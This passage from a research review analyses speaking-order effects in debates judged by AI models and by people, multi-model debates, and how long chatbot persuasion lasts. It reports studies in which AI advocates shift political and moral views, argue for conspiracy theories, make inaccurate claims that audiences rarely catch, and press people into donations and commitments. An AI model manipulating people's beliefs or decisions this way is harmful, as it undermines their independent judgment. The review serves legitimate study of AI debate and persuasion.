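It is less clear why the small models favoured the first argument. They may have formed an opinion from the opening argument and kept it, as the elaboration account says thoughtful people do, but that would be odd in the weakest judges. Or they may have preferred one answer label. The researchers measured how strongly each model preferred "Statement 1" to "Statement 2", so a model that tends to answer "Statement 1" would show the same pattern if the correct statement carried that label whenever its argument came first. An experimenter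 could separate the two explanations by swapping the labels and the order of the arguments independently.

The small models also differed from Claude Sonnet 4 in how they answered, not just in size. Their answers came from the probabilities they gave to the two statements in a single pass, apparently without any written reasoning, whereas judges were generally prompted to reason step by step before answering. Larger models might show the same bias if they had to answer immediately, and small ones might show less of it if they could reason first.

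Carro and colleagues conclude that position bias depends on both the format and the judge. That is a fair summary of the two experiments, but we can't tell from them how much each factor matters, because the 2025 experiment had a different judge, questions without correct answers, and openers who chose their own side. Claude 3.5 Haiku might have favoured the first side or neither in a simultaneous debate. A proper comparison would give the same judges the same questions in both formats.

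The 2026 experiment also guarded against order effects in panels of AI judges, which read one another's opinions before deciding. The researchers printed the panel's first-round opinions in one order and the second-round opinions in reverse, so that every judge's opinions had the same average position. This is not enough on its own if the readers favour recent information. For example, if the opinions of judges A and B appear in the order A, B, B, A, and readers follow Anderson's running average with a weight of 0.6 on each new opinion, A's opinions carry 64% of the weight and B's only 34%, because A's opinion comes last. The researchers also shuffled which judges held the correct belief from debate to debate, which was better protection.

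### Debates in which the models persuade one another

The word "debate" also covers a different procedure, in which several models discuss a question and then settle on an answer themselves, without a separate judge. The models that speak are also the audience, so a model that speaks last may have been persuaded before its turn.

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, studied groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The groups answered about 800 multiple-choice questions, mostly in science and mathematics, over four rounds, and each model read everything said before its turn. A majority vote of the final answers decided the outcome. The researchers placed the stronger model either first or last in every round and repeated the comparison with ten combinations of models.

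The useful cases are those where the stronger and weaker models gave different answers alone and the group ended up with one of the two. The stronger model's answer prevailed in about 80% of these cases when it spoke first and about 59% when it spoke last, a primacy effect of 21 percentage points. The groups were only slightly more accurate when the stronger model went first (68.8% against 66.4%).

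Only the first model's opening answer is independent, because the later models have all read someone else's answer. A stronger model that speaks last faces two opponents, the second of which has already read the first one's answer, so its disadvantage may come partly from being outnumbered. An experimenter could test this with pairs of models, where no majority can form before the last one speaks.

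Part of the effect seems to come from the stronger model giving way. When Xu and colleagues told the stronger model to be less agreeable but still had it speak last, its answer prevailed about 10 points more often, recovering a little under half of what it had lost by speaking last. Group accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Telling it to be more agreeable had the opposite effect. An advocate in a debate before a judge can't give way like this, because its instructions forbid it to change sides, so the primacy effect in these groups doesn't give an advocate a reason to speak first.

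Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and others, who rearranged answers that models had written independently and found that later answers had more influence on the outcome. If both results hold, speaking first helps because it shapes what the others write next, while being read last helps when the texts are already fixed.

The advantage of speaking first doesn't always last to the end of a debate. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues had three models debate political questions as a Republican, a Democrat and an American with no stated party. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements, and another model scored the debaters' attitudes from 1 to 7. The researchers tried all six speaking orders. When the Republican spoke first, all three debaters leaned further right in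 the early rounds, and when the Democrat spoke first, they leaned further left. By the closing statements, attitudes tended to be the same whether a partisan or the neutral speaker had opened.

In the study's statistical tests, order affected average attitudes on abortion, climate change and gun violence. But those averages cover the whole debate, including the early rounds, where the difference occurred. The difference disappeared before the final judgment, so it doesn't count as an order effect.

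The effect may have faded here and not in the groups of three because these debates were longer. But in a pilot study, Xu and colleagues found that agreement and accuracy had mostly levelled off by the fourth round, so extra rounds might not have changed much. The assigned roles seem at least as important. A model told to support the Republican Party is following its instructions when it returns to that position, whereas a model answering a physics question has no instructions to defend its first guess.

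In a third experiment of this type, order made almost no difference. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used two copies of Llama 3.3 to decide whether a passage supported an answer to a search query. One copy started from the position that the passage was relevant and the other that it was irrelevant. Either could switch positions, and if they still disagreed after two rounds, a person decided.

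Ban and colleagues then swapped which position came first. The label changed for only 22 of the 676 passages on which the models reached agreement. The position that came second won both times in 14 of these, and the position that came first won both times in the other 8. The net order effect is less than 1 point towards recency, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. This is much stronger evidence of no effect than the small mock-jury experiments could give, although it leaves out the passages on which the models never agreed.

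Speaking order had little chance to matter in this procedure. Each model wrote its argument from the previous round's record without seeing what the other was writing, so neither really spoke first. Both could also read the passage, which usually settled the question. When Ban and colleagues applied the method to over 100,000 passages, the models agreed after one round about 90% of the time.

Two different labels for one passage can't both be right, so the 22 changes reveal 22 errors, or an average error rate of at least 1.6% across the two orders. Ban and colleagues also compared the debates' labels with those of human experts. The debates were right 95.2% of the time in one order and 93.7% in the other, averaging the success rates on relevant and irrelevant passages. Most of the mistakes were therefore the same in both orders, so reversing the order could not have exposed them.

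## Rival AI advocates before human audiences

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one debate between two AI systems about a detective story and choose between two suspects. One system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. When the system accusing the culprit spoke first, 63% of the judges chose correctly, compared with 41% when it spoke second.

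When the culprit's accuser spoke first, 63% of judges were right, meaning they chose the first speaker. When the culprit's accuser spoke second, 41% were right, so 59% chose the first speaker. Across all 369 judges, the first speaker won about 61% of the votes. A debater would therefore expect about 61% of the votes when speaking first and 39% when speaking second, an order effect of about −21 points (primacy).

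In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical trick, such as padding or jargon, but the 72 people who read debates without tricks chose the first speaker even more often, 71% of the time.

The format gave neither side much advantage from replying to the other. Each debater gave an account of the events, an accusation and a rebuttal, and the same debater went first at every stage. The researchers generated each rebuttal from a fixed summary of the opponent's accusation, so both sides answered the same amount of material. The judges could not vote until they had marked all six speeches as read, so they could not submit an answer partway through. If the judges did prefer the first speaker, the cause was probably the order itself.

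### The first speaker or the easier story

The experiment used only four stories, and Liu and colleagues kept one speaking order for each. The side accusing the real culprit spoke first in the stories about a missing quarterback and a stolen necklace, and second in those about a missing briefcase and a stolen trophy. Liu and colleagues call this balanced, and it does keep a preference for first speakers from favouring the true side overall. But nobody read the same debate in the opposite order, so the order was not counterbalanced, and the 63% and the 41% come from people who read different stories.

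Among the 242 people who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% for the quarterback story, 66% for the necklace, 51% for the trophy and 29% for the briefcase. There are six ways to pick the two stories in which the culprit's accuser speaks first. The actual choice produces a gap of 29 points in average accuracy between the two pairs of stories, and the opposite choice produces the same gap in reverse. No other choice produces a gap of more than 14 points. If order made no difference and these percentages reflected only how hard each debate was, a random choice would therefore produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, one time in three. Liu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001, but their test treats the judges as independent and does not account for the fact that they shared four stories.

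Two other sets of figures make a real order effect more plausible. The stories came from a website, 5-Minute Mystery, whose readers vote on which suspects are guilty. Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge the same debates. The table compares how often each group sided with the first speaker. The website column counts only the guilty votes for the two suspects and gives the share that went to the first speaker's suspect. The last column covers only the debates without tricks.

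| Story | First speaker accused | Human judges | Website readers | AI judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterback | the culprit | 72% | 84% | 3 of 6 |
| Necklace | the culprit | 66% | 53% | 2 of 6 |
| Briefcase | the innocent rival | 71% | 42% | 3 of 6 |
| Trophy | the innocent rival | 49% | 14% | 1 of 6 |

On average, 48% of the website votes went to the suspect whom the first speaker accused, so the first speakers did not have easier cases. The human judges still sided with them about 64% of the time. The effect was clearest in the trophy debates, where most website readers rejected the case against the innocent suspect but half of the judges accepted it when it came first.

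The website votes are an imperfect benchmark, because the website's readers had the whole story while the judges had only the clues that the debaters presented. In the necklace story, the thief's high heels left marks on the carpet. Of the judges who relied on physical evidence, 85% were right, compared with 25% of the others. The debater who had that clue also spoke first, so the clue's effect on the votes can't be separated from the effect of speaking first.

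The AI judges read the same words as the human judges and chose the first speaker in only 9 of 24 verdicts, so the opening side's text was not obviously stronger. But AI judges can also show order effects, as the small models tested by Carro and colleagues did, so their verdicts are a doubtful measure of which text was stronger.

It seems more likely than not that people favoured the first speaker, though the size of the effect is very uncertain. An experimenter could easily run a better test by printing each debate in both orders, since the rebuttals do not depend on the opponent's wording. If the true side won 60% of the votes in one order and 40% in the other, about 95 judges per order would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

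If the primacy effect is real, it is the opposite of the recency effect that most of the mock-jury experiments found. One possible reason is that these judges had not read the story, so the first debater gave them their first account of what happened. Pyszczynski and Wrightsman's jurors also seemed to favour the side that gave the first full account. If this explanation is right, the primacy effect should shrink when judges read a neutral summary before the debate.

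### Other experiments with human judges

Carro and colleagues' 2026 human experiments were larger, with 507 people, but they don't settle whether order affects people's judgments. The researchers prepared every debate in both printed orders to cancel out any position bias, and their main results for people combine the two. Among the 92 people who answered a question after reading a debate about it, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. That average could arise if order made no difference, or if people were right about 79% of the time in one order and 36% in the other. The data are public, so someone could analyze the two orders separately.

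In another part of the study, 105 people read a debate and then discussed the question with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers. The researchers randomly chose which model spoke first, which makes this a proper test of order. However, only 15 people changed their answer during the discussion, so the test could detect only a very large effect.

No published experiment seems to have varied the order in which people consult two rival AI advocates. In the nearest design, from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI system argued for a conspiracy theory and participants then received a corrective debriefing, which cut their belief by 19.2 points and left it lower than before the conversation. This is consistent with a recency effect, but everyone got the correction last, so the study can't isolate the effect of order. The correction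 may have worked because it had better evidence, or because people trust a correction from the researchers.

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), people also had two conversations in a row, first with a chatbot and then with someone else online about the same issue. Those whose chatbot had opposed their view shifted their opinions most. The second conversation was not with a rival advocate, so this experiment can't measure an order effect either.

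### How long AI persuasion lasts

When two advocates speak days apart, the order effect depends partly on how much of the first one's influence lasts. Experimenters have measured how much influence lasts after people hear a single AI advocate.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), UK adults discussed political issues with a chatbot that argued for an assigned position. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect on their views remained. The news site PsyPost describes a study of voters, led by Lin, in which about a third of the initial shift remained some weeks later.

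Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed people for longer. They contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months after a conversation (median ten months). The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point scale of agreement, leaving about 14%. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

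In two experiments, the effects of talking with an AI had not faded after two weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that a chatbot's influence on moral judgments was at least as large after two weeks as it was at first, though only about 50 people took part. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), with 400 participants, found that a dialogue meant to make people more willing to admit they might be wrong kept its full effect for 14 days. That general attitude may well last longer than a position on one policy, since nobody is arguing against it.

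Results after one to two months are less consistent for beliefs about recent events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) tested chatbots in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of Charlie Kirk. Participants' belief in conspiracy theories fell immediately after the conversation, but one to two months later it was lower in only some of the analyses.

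### Two AI briefs in one sitting

Nobody has directly tested what happens when someone reads two opposing AI briefs one after the other, so any prediction is an inference, mostly from experiments with human speakers and written evidence.

Forgetting should matter little, because little time passes between reading the two briefs. The mock-jury experiments suggest a recency effect, but mainly when people read the evidence one item at a time. Qiao and Lagnado's participants saw all of one side's evidence together and showed no clear order effect. Two separate briefs resemble that layout more closely.

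Length may favour the first brief. Hackenburg and colleagues counted about 37 checkable claims in an average AI conversation, compared with about 12 when they held the AI to the length and speed of human messages. Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts a shift towards primacy in series of 17 or more items. A single AI brief with 37 claims would exceed that threshold, and the reader would already be tired when starting the second brief. Liu and colleagues' result also points towards primacy, although their debaters alternated in short speeches.

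The first brief therefore seems slightly more likely to benefit from the order, but the evidence is weak enough that an advocate shouldn't give up much to go first. If the second advocate has read the first brief, the advantage of being able to reply could easily outweigh the order effect. The reader can also weaken an order effect by keeping both briefs open. Imhoff and Nickolaus's law students could turn back to the earlier demand, and the order of the demands made almost no difference to the sentences they gave.

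### One chatbot on Monday and its rival on Friday

If a person talks to one chatbot, talks to its rival days later, and decides that same day, forgetting favours the second chatbot. Voters' conversations with chatbots could well follow this pattern. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots arguing for either side often moved opposition voters by 10 points or more.

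None of the persistence figures covers four days, but the one-month figure gives a rough estimate. If 39% of an effect remains after 30 days and it shrinks by the same proportion each day, 88% remains on Friday. If it instead follows an Ebbinghaus-type curve, (1 + *t*)^(−0.27) with *t* in days, about 64% remains. After ten months, steady shrinkage would leave practically nothing and the Ebbinghaus-type curve would leave 21%. Hackenburg and colleagues measured 14%, which lies between the two, so the true share on Friday is probably between 64% and 88%.

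According to the fading theory, the order effect is the sum of the two advocates' immediate effects multiplied by the share of its effect that the earlier one has lost. If each chatbot moves opinion by 12.9 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up sample, the sum is 25.8. Friday's chatbot would then gain about 3 points from speaking last if Monday's had lost 12% of its effect, and about 9 points if it had lost 36%. The two-week experiments found no fading, so even 3 points could be too high.

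This advantage would shrink if the person decided later. A month after Friday, both conversations would have lost most of their influence, and the estimated order effect is about 1 point or less.

This calculation leaves out some features of chatbots. A user can ask Friday's chatbot to answer Monday's arguments, which gives the later advocate a reply advantage even though the two systems never interact. But a user whom Monday's chatbot has convinced may never open Friday's. That would help Monday's chatbot more than any primacy effect could, and an experiment that makes everyone consult both would not measure this advantage.

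Chatbot users may also hold on to an opinion formed on Monday more firmly than leaflet readers would. A conversation invites users to respond to each argument, and Chong and Druckman's participants held more stable opinions when they evaluated each statement as they read. If conversation has the same effect, speaking on Friday should be less of an advantage for chatbots than for advocates who send written messages.

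### A question after the first advocate

A chatbot can easily finish by asking users what they now think. This probably helps the first advocate only if other people will see the answer. Hovland, Campbell and Brock found that only opinions written for publication resisted the opposing message. A private rating should therefore do little to protect the first advocate's gains, unlike a post under the user's own name.

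The evidence on private answers is mixed. In the 2026 homeopathy experiments, order mattered only when readers answered a question between the texts. Carro and colleagues had 92 readers record an answer in an anonymous survey before the debate began, and 23 of them changed it afterwards, so a private answer doesn't always fix an opinion. But these readers answered before either side had spoken, so they weren't committing to the first side.

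It is unclear whether telling a chatbot one's opinion counts as private. Other people may never read the conversation, but users might still not want to look inconsistent to a system that responds like a person. An experimenter could test this by telling half the users that the second chatbot can see what they told the first. If users worry about looking inconsistent to a chatbot, that half should change their minds less than the other half.

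A persuasive AI advocate may also seek commitments without an experimenter prompting it. Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and professional canvassers ask people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence. Participants also rated the AI 15 points higher for getting them to make concrete plans and about 13 points higher for getting them to take on growing commitments. The researchers note that these ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. But if someone donates before a rival speaks, the rival cannot get the money back, so the first advocate wins because of when the decision was made.

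Just stating an opinion might preserve some of the influence that Monday's chatbot would otherwise lose by Friday, and so reduce the Friday chatbot's advantage of 3 to 9 points.

### Remedies and what they leave in place

Each of the usual remedies deals with one source of advantage:

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | A systematic advantage for one side | Each person's bias towards the first or last speaker |
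| Simultaneous writing | The reply advantage | Bias from the order of reading |
| Equal replies | The gain from having more speeches | The unanswered last speech, and bias from the order of reading |
| No interim answer | Commitment, and recency from reporting an opinion step by step | Opinions that people form silently |
| Time before deciding | Most of the gain from being fresh in memory | First impressions that outlast the arguments |

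Randomizing the speaking order is fair to the advocates but doesn't improve anyone's judgment. In Liu and colleagues' study, judges were right 63% of the time in one order and 41% in the other. The average is 52%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing between the two suspects. If those figures reflect a real order effect, swapping the speakers would change at least 21 verdicts in every 100, so order alone would cause at least 10 errors per 100 on average.

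This may be tolerable in AI training, where a developer collects thousands of verdicts and errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. That cancellation is little help to a minister who reads two briefs once. A committee can do better by having half its members read the briefs in one order and half in the other before they meet. Their errors will then differ, and discussion may correct them.

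Hackenburg and colleagues warn that when both sides use the same few AI systems, the companies behind those systems could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue. A company that hosts both advocates could also favor one side by choosing who speaks first instead of drawing lots.

Simultaneous writing did not protect the small AI judges from a strong primacy effect. Liu and colleagues' debaters wrote under nearly the same conditions, since neither saw the other's actual wording, and 61% of people still chose the first speaker. Simultaneous writing also leaves the closing speeches unanswered, and audiences may not catch a false claim on their own. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Liu and colleagues reduced this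 danger by forbidding new evidence in the rebuttals, and any simultaneous debate could do the same for its closing speeches.

When both sides in a sequential debate give the same number of speeches, the second speaker answers one more speech than the first. An extra speech for the opener equalises the number of replies but gives the opener the last word. The only way to equalise replies without giving either side the last word is to have both sides close simultaneously.

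Reply length also matters. When Hackenburg and colleagues cut an AI system's messages from about 294 words to about 55 and slowed them to human speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, which is within the range estimated for Friday's advantage. A rule about replies should therefore limit words as well as turns.

Leaving out the interim answer does no harm when the aim is a good decision, though Liu and colleagues' judges gave no interim answer and still seem to have favoured the first speaker. Experimenters who need a starting opinion can ask for it before either side speaks, as Carro and colleagues did, which avoids committing judges to the first advocate.

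Waiting before deciding is most useful when people hear one chatbot on Monday and the other on Friday, where it could cut the later chatbot's estimated advantage from several points to about one. After a month, though, about 60% of both chatbots' effect on opinion would have faded, and people would be deciding largely on the opinions they held before. When someone reads two briefs in one sitting, there is little recency effect for a wait to remove, and any influence the first brief had on how the reader understands the issue may outlast the wait. Rereading both briefs just before the decision would refresh the arguments, but the reader would still have to read one of them first.
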